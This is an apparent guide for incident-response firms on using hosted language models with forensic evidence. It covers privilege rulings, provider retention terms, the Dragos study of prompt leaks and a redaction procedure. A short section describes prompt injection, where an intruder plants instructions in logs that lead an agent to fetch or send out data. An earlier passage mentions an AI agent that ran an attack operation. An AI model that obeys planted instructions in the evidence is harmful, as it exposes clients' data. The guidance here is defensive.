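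These results differ partly because the cases concern different protections. *Heppner* deals mainly with attorney-client privilege, which depends on confidentiality, while *Warner* and *Morgan* deal with work product, which generally survives disclosure to anyone who is not an opponent. The cases disagree mainly on whether a party can create protected work product without a lawyer. *Morgan* also shows that privilege and confidentiality are separate matters, since the plaintiff could protect his own AI-assisted notes but could not put the other side's confidential documents into the same tool.

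Commentators disagree about *Heppner*. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the decision flawed and argue that under it, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege. An article from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association defends the decision, arguing that a generative model acts as an interlocutor. The critics' concern about footnote 3 is reasonable, because it would be alarming if courts applied the footnote to every outside service that handles a lawyer's text.

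### An enterprise service at a lawyer's direction

No ruling described here decides the case that matters most to a response firm, that of a lawyer telling investigators to use a business service with strict terms. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists non-public tools and counsel's direction among the questions Rakoff left open, and the National Law Review also calls the issue unresolved. Morgan Lewis (2026) reads the early decisions as giving such use more protection than the use of a consumer account.

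It does look stronger when tested against Rakoff's reasons. The lawyer's instruction supplies the legal purpose and answers the main objection on work product. Rakoff suggested that, had counsel directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional acting as the lawyer's agent, as in *Kovel*. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the opinion's statement that privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship". The safer argument is that the human investigator is the lawyer's agent and the model is the investigator's tool.

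Confidentiality then depends on the contract. A ban on training removes one of Rakoff's objections, but Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* warns that enterprise versions may also permit disclosure to regulators and other third parties. Before the first prompt, the investigator should ask the lawyer to state in writing whether they are directing the analysis for legal advice or expected litigation, and whether they have approved the service and its terms for that purpose. A separate team can handle routine repairs so that the privileged work does not look like ordinary business.

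Privilege may not last if the investigator later gives evidence. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a federal judge has held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions. The team had not kept a complete record of them. Strict secrecy can also cause trouble with prosecutors. The US Justice Department has told them to assess whether companies can justify zero data retention, according to Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026).

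### Is a model provider just another cloud host?

Many clients already keep their logs in a cloud company's data centre, and lawyers store privileged files the same way. If that doesn't breach an NDA or waive privilege, then arguably neither does sending a prompt under an equally strict contract. Dominguez Braswell reasoned similarly in *Morgan*, pointing out that Gmail users do not give up all confidentiality just because Google hosts their messages.

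Rakoff rejected the comparison, reasoning that using cloud software doesn't make anything privileged either. This is a good answer to the claim that using a model creates privilege, but it doesn't explain why using one should destroy existing protection when storing the same information with a cloud host does not. Testing the comparison therefore requires looking more closely at what the model provider and the cloud host each do.

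A log host and a model provider can serve the same purpose when they handle a customer's data, since the host stores logs and the provider computes an answer, both for the customer. Their purposes differ if the model provider trains on the prompt or stores it to look for misuse across all its customers.

Confidential data is more likely to be read by a provider's staff when it is sent to a hosted language model than when it is stored with a cloud host. The model needs readable text, and an employee may read a forensic prompt that a misuse filter has flagged. A storage host seldom needs to read what it stores, and a customer can sometimes encrypt the data with a key the host doesn't have.

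Prompts also gather sensitive information in one place. In the invented case, the cloud store might hold all 20,000 events, most of them routine. A single prompt could contain the 200 that matter, part of the network map and a question that reveals what the investigators suspect, with the answer stored beside it. Someone who stole only the store's logs would still have to identify the important events and interpret them. A breach of the store could do more damage overall, because it holds far more data and usually keeps it for longer, but the prompt adds a second place from which the evidence can leak.

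The argument is convincing if the company that already hosts the logs also runs the model under the same confidentiality terms, and does not train on the prompts, store them or let the model's developer review them. It is weak if a separate provider runs the model and does any of these things. An NDA that permits disclosure to one named host does not permit disclosure to another company just because the two are technically similar.

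### The map and the script

Suppose that in the invented case the NDA lets the response firm share information only with subcontractors the client has approved in writing, and the client has not approved any model provider. An outside lawyer directs the investigation. The script attacks a flaw in the firm's remote-access software that the maker has not yet patched, and the maker has asked the investigators not to disclose it. Another response team has sent notes on the script, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

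| Duty | Map of 60 hosts | Malicious script |
|---|---|---|
| NDA | Needs the client's written approval | Probably the same: the intruder wrote it, but the response firm obtained it through the job |
| Traffic Light Protocol | No label applies | The other team's notes must stay inside; the label does not cover the copy found on the client's machines |
| Embargo | Must not go out with a note of which hosts have the flaw | The attack code must wait for the patch or the maker's consent |
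| Trade secrets | Possible, though the map's commercial value is debatable | Unlikely for the code; likely for any stolen designs inside it |
| Professional secrecy and DORA | Neither applies to an ordinary engineering firm; either could if the client were a law office or a bank | The same |
| Privilege | The map existed before the lawyer arrived, so it is not privileged; the lawyer's questions about it may be | The code is not privileged; an analysis written for the lawyer may be |

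The NDA protects the network's layout as well as the host names, so renaming the hosts does not make the map shareable. The analyst should keep the map in-house and use ordinary software to trace which machines could reach the payroll server. If the client and the lawyer approve, the analyst could send a hosted model the parts of the script that only disguise its contents. Someone would first need to decode enough of the script locally to separate those parts from the attack code.

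## Comparing what providers keep and who may read it

Before the client and the lawyer in the invented case can approve a hosted model, they need to know what the provider does with a prompt after answering it. This can differ between models on the same provider's service. In October 2026, Amazon's cloud stored nothing when a customer sent a prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, but if the customer sent the same prompt to Claude Fable 5, Amazon kept it for up to 30 days and its staff could read it.

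### Questions to ask of any terms

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a provider stores data, how long it keeps the data, and what it does with them. Forensic evidence calls for a slightly longer list:

1. **What does the provider store?** Besides prompts and answers, it may keep uploaded files and the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that flag or block requests that look like misuse.
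2. **For how long, and from when?** OpenAI deletes material from its older Assistants interface 30 days after the customer deletes it. If the customer never does, OpenAI keeps it indefinitely.
3. **Where?** OpenAI offers approved customers storage and processing in Europe, but account data and usage statistics may still go elsewhere.
4. **Who may read it, and what has to happen first?**
5. **What extends the period?**
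6. **Does any answer depend on the model, the product or the platform?**

The sixth question matters most in practice, because a customer can have excellent terms for one feature and poor terms for another. OpenAI offers zero data retention (ZDR) to approved customers, but ZDR does not cover several API features. Even with ZDR, uploaded files and saved conversations stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. Under these terms, OpenAI does not store 200 log events that an analyst pastes into a request, but it does store the same events if the analyst uploads them as a file. If the model calls an outside MCP server, that server's operator applies its own retention policy to the data it receives.

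### What the main services keep

Anthropic uses the term "Covered Models" for models it considers risky enough to need extra safeguards, currently Fable and Mythos from version 5 onwards. For its other models, the customer's existing agreement applies, which may include zero data retention (ZDR). According to Anthropic, ZDR did not cover beta products in June, and the company still kept classifier results.

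Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the customer chooses a setting that limits what AWS may store and read. "None" forbids storage, "default" accepts the model's own terms, and "aws_review" also allows AWS staff to read what AWS has stored. Fable 5 and 5.1 require "aws_review", and requests to them fail under a stricter setting. A company can also prevent its staff from loosening the setting. This works better than a written rule because an analyst in a hurry gets an error message and the prompt is not stored. However, the setting covers only one region at a time, so a firm that forbids storage in Frankfurt must forbid it separately in Ireland.

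The table lists the default terms. The entries for Google's Gemini models and for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud date from 2025, and the Microsoft entry comes from an answer on the company's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025). Customers should confirm both entries before relying on them.

| Service | What it keeps, and for how long | Who holds it, and who may read it | What can extend storage | Terms from |
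|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, Covered Models | Prompts and answers, at least 30 days | Anthropic; a small group of approved reviewers, for example after a safety flag | A safety investigation or a legal duty | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days; some features keep data until the customer deletes them | OpenAI; staff review is possible unless the customer's terms exclude it | A legal duty, or a need to protect OpenAI or others from harm | OpenAI, November 2026 |
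| Amazon Bedrock, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | AWS, whose staff may read them; Anthropic receives nothing | Ask AWS | AWS, October 2026 |
| Google Cloud, Covered Models | Prompts and answers, at least 30 days | The data stay in Google's cloud; ask who reviews flagged prompts | As for Anthropic's API | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Google's paid Gemini API | Prompts and answers, 55 days | Google; authorised staff may assess flagged prompts | A legal duty | Google, 2025 |
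| Microsoft Foundry, Covered Models | Prompts and answers, at least 30 days | Ask Microsoft and Anthropic | As for Anthropic's API | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI models | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Microsoft; OpenAI has no access | Ask Microsoft | Microsoft Q&A, February 2025 |

Two entries in the table are hard to reconcile, because Anthropic describes 30 days as the minimum retention period on every platform, while AWS describes it as the maximum. A customer who has to promise a client a deletion date should ask AWS which is correct. Customers using Microsoft's Foundry should also ask whether stored data stay with Microsoft, because Anthropic says that they stay with the cloud company on Amazon's and Google's platforms but doesn't say this about Microsoft's.

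### The dispute over 30-day storage

Anthropic introduced the minimum on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which belong to what it calls the Mythos class, its most capable models. Customers who had negotiated ZDR lost it for traffic to the new models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) noted that customers could not opt out and that any software supplier could switch to such a model overnight. A response firm's prompts could therefore fall under the new terms even if the firm had not chosen the model.

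Buying the model through a cloud company did not avoid the rule. In June, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS share their prompts, including any evidence in them, with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. By October, AWS had stopped sharing prompts and was doing any human review itself. Anyone who had approved Bedrock in spring on the understanding that the developer never saw prompts would have been relying on a false assumption that summer, until the sharing stopped.

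Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the requirement, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Anthropic considered storage essential, though it had predicted in an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that the decision would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

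OpenAI, its main competitor, did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for misuse across many requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. OpenAI was then testing PSP with a few customers. It limited the system to business and API customers, so personal ChatGPT subscriptions were not covered.

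On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 companies. EFS lets customers keep the stored prompts in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts on their own servers. The system is in public beta, with Foundry support still to come.

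The 30-day minimum still applies to customers without EFS or the interim arrangement, including for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list on 9 November. Willing's headline therefore overstates the change by describing it as dropping the requirement.

### How a provider can monitor text it does not keep

Under EFS, the customer's prompts and the model's answers are encrypted with the customer's own keys and stored in space the customer rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then scan a rolling window of this traffic for patterns, such as an attempt to develop an attack or signs that someone is using a stolen access key.

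If they find one, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects it and checks its own records to see what happened. The team can also feed these alerts into its SIEM. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the text never goes to Anthropic.

EFS has three parts that customers switch on separately: storage in their own account, their own encryption keys, and review by software alone. A supplier that says it "uses EFS" may have enabled only one of them. When evidence is involved, the response firm should ask the supplier about all three.

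PSP also works on text that the customer stores. Its software reads related requests together and tells OpenAI only the category and severity of any suspected misuse, while the customer receives the full alert. A customer who wants to appeal against a suspension can choose to show OpenAI the prompts. OpenAI's documentation now describes three arrangements whose names are easy to confuse:

| Arrangement | Where the prompts are | Can OpenAI's staff read them? |
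|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | No |
| Private Retention with PSP | On OpenAI's servers, encrypted | No, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | On OpenAI's servers, if a classifier flags them | Yes |

After written notice, OpenAI may withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers and apply one of the other two arrangements instead. It may impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A response firm that has promised a client ZDR should make sure such a notice reaches the person running the investigation as well as the accounts department.

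In both systems, the provider's software can still read the text. A program has to decrypt a prompt to judge what it is about, so the customer's keys protect against curious employees and thieves but not against the monitoring itself. The customer must trust that the program reports only what the provider says it reports. Hardware can help by shielding data from a machine's operator and by proving which software the machine is running. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes such techniques and lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are a weak point because a new version could read or report more than the one the customer approved.

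### What the customer takes on

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills for storage and moving data in and out. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observes that ZDR moves the forensic burden to the customer without removing it. He also warns that PSP detects misuse but does not give a company a record it could use in its own investigations. The lack of such a record may matter if US prosecutors ask the company to justify using ZDR.

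Stored prompts reveal what investigators know about the intruder, and an intruder who still controls the victim's cloud account could read any prompts kept there. The engineering firm should therefore keep this storage outside the environment under investigation. If the response firm provides the storage instead, it needs a separate store and key for each client, with a deletion date that matches the contract so that it doesn't permanently keep data a provider would have deleted after 30 days.

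### Whether providers need to keep prompts at all

Providers have a good safety reason to look across requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation alone might come from an administrator. Pogorelec cites a September report by Anthropic on an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A filter that discards each request after checking it would probably miss much of this activity.

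Regulated companies generally do not dispute this. According to Anthropic's summary, they object because each new supplier that holds data requires them to notify clients, change contracts and arrange audits. Some material, such as privileged documents and unpublished financial information, may be read only by people the company has cleared, which excludes a model provider's reviewers even if the provider logs their access carefully.

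Detecting misuse requires stored data, but the provider doesn't necessarily have to hold it. EFS and PSP are both built on that distinction, which weakens Anthropic's original claim that it had to hold the data itself. It is less clear whether the newer systems catch as much misuse. Microsoft has warned customers that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews flagged text. Sending alerts to the customer is also a weakness, because a dishonest customer can ignore them. OpenAI keeps a limited signal so that it can still act, and both companies approve customers in advance. For an established response firm with a known client, that approval seems an adequate substitute for having outsiders read the evidence.

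### Attack code and flagged prompts

Houze's example of a suspicious sequence could also describe an investigation. An analyst may cover the same three subjects by asking which flaw the intruder used, how the remote access worked and why the security software missed it. Systems that look across requests are therefore likely to flag investigators more often than ordinary customers, and possibly more often than the old single-request filters did.

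What happens to a flagged prompt depends on the provider's terms. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts to Covered Models for longer than 30 days, and it gives no maximum period for flagged material from these models. It records each reviewer's access in a log that the reviewer cannot alter. In 2025, its general terms for business customers allowed it to keep flagged prompts for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. These are sensible planning figures until Anthropic confirms others.

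A filter can also change which terms apply. Fable 5 may refuse a security question and pass it to the older Opus 4.8. According to Forrester, Anthropic told customers that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes users who don't do security work. AWS's June terms applied the older model's storage rules to the replacement answer. One conversation about a malicious script could therefore leave some text under a 30-day rule and some under none, so the analyst's records should note which model gave each answer.

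ZDR removes most of this risk, but Anthropic's commercial ZDR terms in June made exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. Under the interim arrangement for Fable, which Anthropic may withdraw if it suspects misuse, its real-time filters still check traffic. A classifier result without the prompt reveals little, but a run of cyberattack flags on one night suggests that the customer was handling an incident.

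OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image that its filter flags for manual review, regardless of the customer's retention settings. Investigators sometimes come across such material on compromised machines, so they should never send a folder of unexamined pictures to a hosted model. Anyone who finds illegal images should stop and follow the national rules on reporting them.

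Before sending attack code, the response firm can ask the provider whether approved security work gets different filters or a different review process. It should also ask how appeals work and who will contact whom if a classifier blocks the account, since the firm could lose access while responding to an intrusion.

### When a court orders a provider to keep everything

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting prompts it intended to delete. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might have contained evidence. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said that the order affected most ChatGPT users and API customers without ZDR. The order did not cover customers with ZDR or those using ChatGPT Enterprise.

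OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold those it had already preserved. An API prompt sent on 14 May without ZDR should have been deleted by mid-June. OpenAI still held it on 26 September, 135 days after it was sent, and for some time afterwards.

The customers had no part in the newspaper's lawsuit and no practical way to stop the order. An incident response firm that had promised to have every copy destroyed within 30 days would have had to break that promise. The firm's contract with its client should therefore promise deletion "unless the law requires the provider to keep the data", and require the firm to tell the client if it learns of such an order.

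ZDR protects well against this kind of order because the provider has no stored prompts to preserve. Storing prompts in the customer's own account protects against orders in the provider's lawsuits, but not in the customer's. If the engineering firm expects to be sued over the breach, it may have to preserve those prompts as evidence and switch off any automatic deletion.

### Does work for a client count as internal?

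Anthropic's interim ZDR for Fable is open to eligible customers for their "own internal business applications". The engineering firm's use fits that description if it investigates its own network under its own account. It is less clear whether the response firm's use does.

The firm's use of the tool could count as internal because only its employees use it and the firm does not sell access to Claude. An accountant's spreadsheet is still internal software when it contains a client's figures. But the evidence belongs to a client, who pays for the findings. Anthropic also deals separately with products built on Claude, some of which may offer ZDR to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. This suggests that "internal" is meant to exclude services supplied to others, and investigating a breach is such a service in the ordinary sense.

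The wording supports either reading, so the response firm should ask Anthropic before it promises ZDR to anyone. It could ask, "Our analysts use Fable to examine evidence that belongs to our clients, and give the clients written findings. Does our ZDR arrangement cover those prompts?" If the answer is no or slow to come, the client may be able to obtain the arrangement itself and give the analysts access to its account. This also simplifies the contracts, because the client chooses the provider directly. But both companies need to set this up before an intrusion, and the intruder must not be able to access the account.

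### Does 30-day storage breach the GDPR?

The GDPR protects personal data, not proprietary data, and sets no fixed retention limit, whether 30 days or any other period. Under Article 5(1)(e), a controller may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. Willing's claim that regulated companies could not adopt the new models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore wrong as a general statement.

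The Court of Justice of the EU applied this rule in *Digi* (2022). A Hungarian internet company had copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault and left it there for about a year and a half. The Court accepted that making the copy could be compatible with the original purpose, but held that the company could not keep it longer than it needed to run tests and correct errors.

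Once the answer has come back, the investigator no longer needs the provider to store the prompt. The provider keeps it for 30 days to search for misuse, so the lawfulness of that period depends on whether the search requires it. Anthropic's argument that attacks can be spread over many requests is a reasonable justification, and network security is a recognised legitimate interest. OpenAI has also kept API logs for up to 30 days by default for years. If that period were unlawful in itself, a large part of European business would have been breaking the law during that time.

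Storage can still make a prompt unlawful, for example if the safety review makes the provider a controller and the engineering firm has no lawful basis for the disclosure. It also makes the necessity test harder to pass, because a firm that could have had ZDR for the same task will struggle to explain why it accepted 30-day retention. 200 login events should usually pass if names are coded and web addresses removed, but a copied personnel folder probably would not.

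ZDR alone does not ensure compliance with the GDPR, because the regulation's other tests apply whether or not the provider stores the prompt. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner, also quoted by CBINEWS, says only that such systems may help companies comply, depending on the details and on regulators' guidance. The banks' difficulty with Fable 5 is easier to explain by confidentiality duties, supplier rules and promises to clients than by the GDPR's rule on storage.

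### The invented case under two sets of terms

Suppose the analyst sends the first 200 events on day 1 and continues the same conversation until day 10. The software resends the earlier events with each new request, so the last request, on day 10, contains another copy of the first 200.

Under Anthropic's standard terms for Fable 5.2, the copy from day 1 is due for deletion on day 31 and the copy from day 10 on day 40. The events are therefore stored for 39 days, although the retention period is 30. If the analyst had started a new conversation after the first answer and left out the old events, they would have been deleted on day 31. A flag or a legal duty can extend either period, with no stated maximum.

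The second set of terms is zero data retention (ZDR) on OpenAI's API, assuming OpenAI has not withdrawn it by separate notice. OpenAI keeps no copy of the prompt in its abuse-monitoring logs. For up to 24 hours, the machine that ran the model may keep a cache of encrypted numbers that the model computed from the prompt. But if the analyst uploads the events as a file on day 1, ZDR does not cover the file, and OpenAI keeps it until someone deletes it.

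| | Fable 5.2, Anthropic's standard terms | OpenAI's API with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest: one request on day 1 | 30 days | No stored prompt; cache for up to 24 hours |
| Same conversation until day 10 | 39 days | No stored prompt; last cache gone by day 11 |
| Longest | No stated limit, if a classifier flags the prompt or the law requires storage | No limit, if the analyst uploads a file and nobody deletes it |

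Under ZDR, the longest retention is open-ended, but the response firm can prevent it by blocking file uploads and saved conversations in its tool. Under the standard terms, the firm cannot control what the classifier flags for the longest retention, so it has to decide what it would mind a reviewer reading two years later. By then the 14 credentials should be useless, because the firm will have replaced the five valid ones, but the 300 customers will probably still have the same e-mail addresses.

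## How prompts leak, and what to remove before sending

Customers cannot inspect a provider's servers, so they must trust its retention terms. In November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos published a test of whether providers keep to such terms. From July to November, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, put a unique fake secret in each one, and watched for anyone using the secrets. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen, and some services ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

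### How a fake secret locates a leak

A canary token is a unique fake secret whose later use shows where it leaked. Dragos's tokens included web links and working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026). The accounts logged every attempt to use a key. Each secret appeared in only one request, so when somebody tried a key, the researchers could look up the prompt it came from, along with the model, route and privacy setting.

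Many prompts travel through a router, a company that accepts requests through a single API and forwards them to hosts, the companies that run the models. A stolen key shows that someone along the route read the prompt, but not who, so investigators have to compare routes to narrow down the source. For example, if keys sent to host X are stolen whether they go through router A or router B, but keys sent through router A to host Y never are, host X is the likely source.

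Dragos also had to find out which companies were on each route. Every request contained an image link to a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time. The researchers also sent slightly malformed requests, because each router wraps the next company's error message in its own, and the final message reveals the chain. They traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system they could not identify.

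This method detects only thieves who use the planted keys. Someone who only reads a copied prompt, or who wants a network map rather than keys, leaves no trace in Dragos's logs. Three breaches is therefore a minimum. Investigators also can't use the study to estimate the chance that a particular prompt will leak, because the test traffic was not a sample of what ordinary customers send.

### Theft from the providers

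None of the three breached companies knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest, attackers copied every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short windows in late October, which gave them a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more credentials, and attempted to create their own users so they could return. In total, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

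In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag. An intruder who copies requests as they arrive doesn't need a stored copy. Some of the keys stolen in October came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic at the point of entry. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause.

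Three hosting companies have since confirmed incidents of their own, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *Dragos*. Dragos has not named the three companies it found, so they may or may not be the same ones. The assessment in the last column of the table does not come from the companies.

| Company | What happened | Would ZDR have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake; outsiders used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July and search them for credentials | Yes, if it had kept the prompts out of the samples |
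| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests during processing, from 21 October to 8 November | No |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests on to the model's developer, MiniMax; third parties may have read or stored them | Only if every later company on the route honoured it |

Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts. The setting is useful, but it cannot protect a credential from someone reading the traffic.

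### Leaks that needed no break-in

On an open marketplace for model access, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos caught sellers who had offered a low price, switched on request logging and read whatever arrived. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, tried by hand to log in to a server as its administrator with the passwords from two prompts.

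An analyst may end up using such a marketplace without choosing it. One router was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers, though its operator told Dragos that this had stopped. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) mentions another seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. This is a separate problem for forensic work, because a company that can add text to a prompt can change the answer, and the analyst would have no record of the full prompt.

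Some of the cheap access sold on these marketplaces relies on stolen keys. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) describes a study by the identity company Okta of criminals who resell access to well-known models, sometimes at 70 to 90% below the normal price. The sellers use stolen session tokens and API keys, or free credit from fake trial accounts. An investigator whose prompt takes this route has sent evidence through illegally obtained access and has no contract with anyone who handled it.

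Dragos also found that the systems of a Chinese AI lab, which it doesn't name, visited the secret links in over half of the test prompts the lab's models received, and in about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". Prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models led to the same visits, so a seller's location doesn't reliably show where a prompt ends up.

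MiniMax, a Chinese lab, explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) ones, stored them in a log and visited some automatically. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links, and says it found no sign that prompts or answers reached third parties.

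One episode looks worse than automatic scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. A stored list of links would explain the episode equally well. MiniMax admits it kept such a list, but MiniMax is only inferred to be the lab in question.

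Logs often contain links that work like passwords, such as those for resetting an account or downloading a private file, so anyone who can read a stored prompt can use the links in it. Logs also contain links to the intruder's servers. If a provider's scanner visits one, the intruder may see the visit and realise that somebody is examining the attack.

### How far the result reaches a direct contract

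Dragos tested services including routers, a resale marketplace, companies that host other developers' models, and large US providers. The three break-ins were at hosting companies. The worst findings therefore concern services that an established response firm can avoid, and they do not show that prompts leak from a large developer's API under a business contract.

These findings don't rule out leaks at the large developers either. Cornelißen reports that one large US provider fetched a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. The visit shows that the provider had at least kept the link. It doesn't show that anyone read the prompt or that the provider's terms forbade keeping the link, and a search service may have ordinary reasons to revisit web addresses. A large provider could also have an intruder that Dragos's bait did not catch.

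In the German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), Dragos ranks the ways to access a language model. Running the model oneself is best, followed by buying directly from its developer. A router is acceptable if the customer picks the companies behind it, and reseller marketplaces are best avoided. This ranking seems right for forensic evidence, because each additional company that handles the prompt gives intruders another place to intercept it and is another sub-processor that the client has to authorise. A cloud platform that runs the model on its own machines is closer to a direct purchase than to a router, since the customer knows in advance which company will receive the prompt.

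The largest public response came from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's offer of one model), some as a precaution, and notified all potentially affected customers. It has not named the three providers, and it stresses that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing, checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding, and requiring validation before it restores any endpoint's ZDR status.

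Regular testing would be an improvement, because the label had previously rested largely on providers' own claims. Customers still have to choose the right settings. According to anoni.net, OpenRouter's account setting against training excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that store them. Separate settings are needed to limit a request to ZDR endpoints and to exclude providers that may store data. Dragos advises customers to check that changing a privacy setting changes where their requests go.

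### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Evidence from an intrusion includes text that the intruder wrote, and language models do not reliably distinguish material they should analyse from instructions they should follow. An intruder can therefore influence what an agent does next by planting a sentence in a file or log field. The security company Red Canary warns that a single malicious issue report on the code-sharing site GitHub could lead an agent to disclose private code and salary information.

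An agent investigating a breach could fetch records that the analyst never asked for, all of which would then go to the model provider, or it could send data to an address the intruder chose. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the evidence helps somewhat but is not reliable. Limiting what the agent can do is safer. An agent that reads logs rarely needs e-mail or web access, and its searches can be restricted to the machines and dates under investigation. Even read-only web access is risky, because a request for a page can carry data out.

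### A procedure for removing secrets and names

Analysts control a prompt only until they send it, so they have to remove anything that must stay secret beforehand. McDaniel makes this argument for GitGuardian, which sells software for this purpose, but the Dragos results independently support it.

1. Revoke live credentials first, since attackers tried Dragos's keys within hours. If the firm has to leave a credential active for a while, perhaps so as not to alert the intruder, it should keep every extract that might contain it in-house.
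2. Scan the extract for secrets and replace each with a label such as *[password-01]*. The same password should always get the same label, so that the model can see when two accounts share one. Add any newly found credential to the list for revocation.
3. Replace names, hosts and addresses with consistent substitutes. Links need their secret parts removed, and writing *hxxp* for *http* makes it less likely that software will visit them.
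4. Keep the table that links substitutes to real names on a local machine that the intruder cannot reach. Leave the passwords out of it. Nobody needs to restore them, and a tidy list of every password in the investigation would be a gift to a thief.
5. Check the result before sending it. Search for every real name in the table, the company's domain and any credential already known, and have a person read at least a sample.
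6. Restore the names locally once the answer has arrived. If the answer contains a substitute that isn't in the table, the model has made an error that someone must resolve. The restored text must not go back into the same conversation.

The substitutes should be random. Some tools use a hash of the name, which produces the same substitute each time without a lookup table, but anyone with a staff list can hash all 1,200 names and look for matches. Hashing IPv4 addresses is no safer, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and one graphics card can hash them all in less than a minute. A hash that also depends on a secret key avoids this problem as long as the key stays secret.

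Here are three invented log lines from the engineering firm:

```
02:14:07 FIN-LT-07 login user=m.keller from=203.0.113.24 ok
02:16:31 FIN-LT-07 command user=m.keller "connect payroll-db-01
         user=svc-backup password=Winter-Kiln-83"
02:16:33 payroll-db-01 login user=svc-backup from=10.0.4.17 ok
```

After the procedure, the analyst sends this:

```
02:14:07 host-012 login user=user-0417 from=outside-001 ok
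02:16:31 host-012 command user=user-0417 "connect host-031
         user=service-0009 password=[password-01]"
02:16:33 host-031 login user=service-0009 from=host-012-address ok
```

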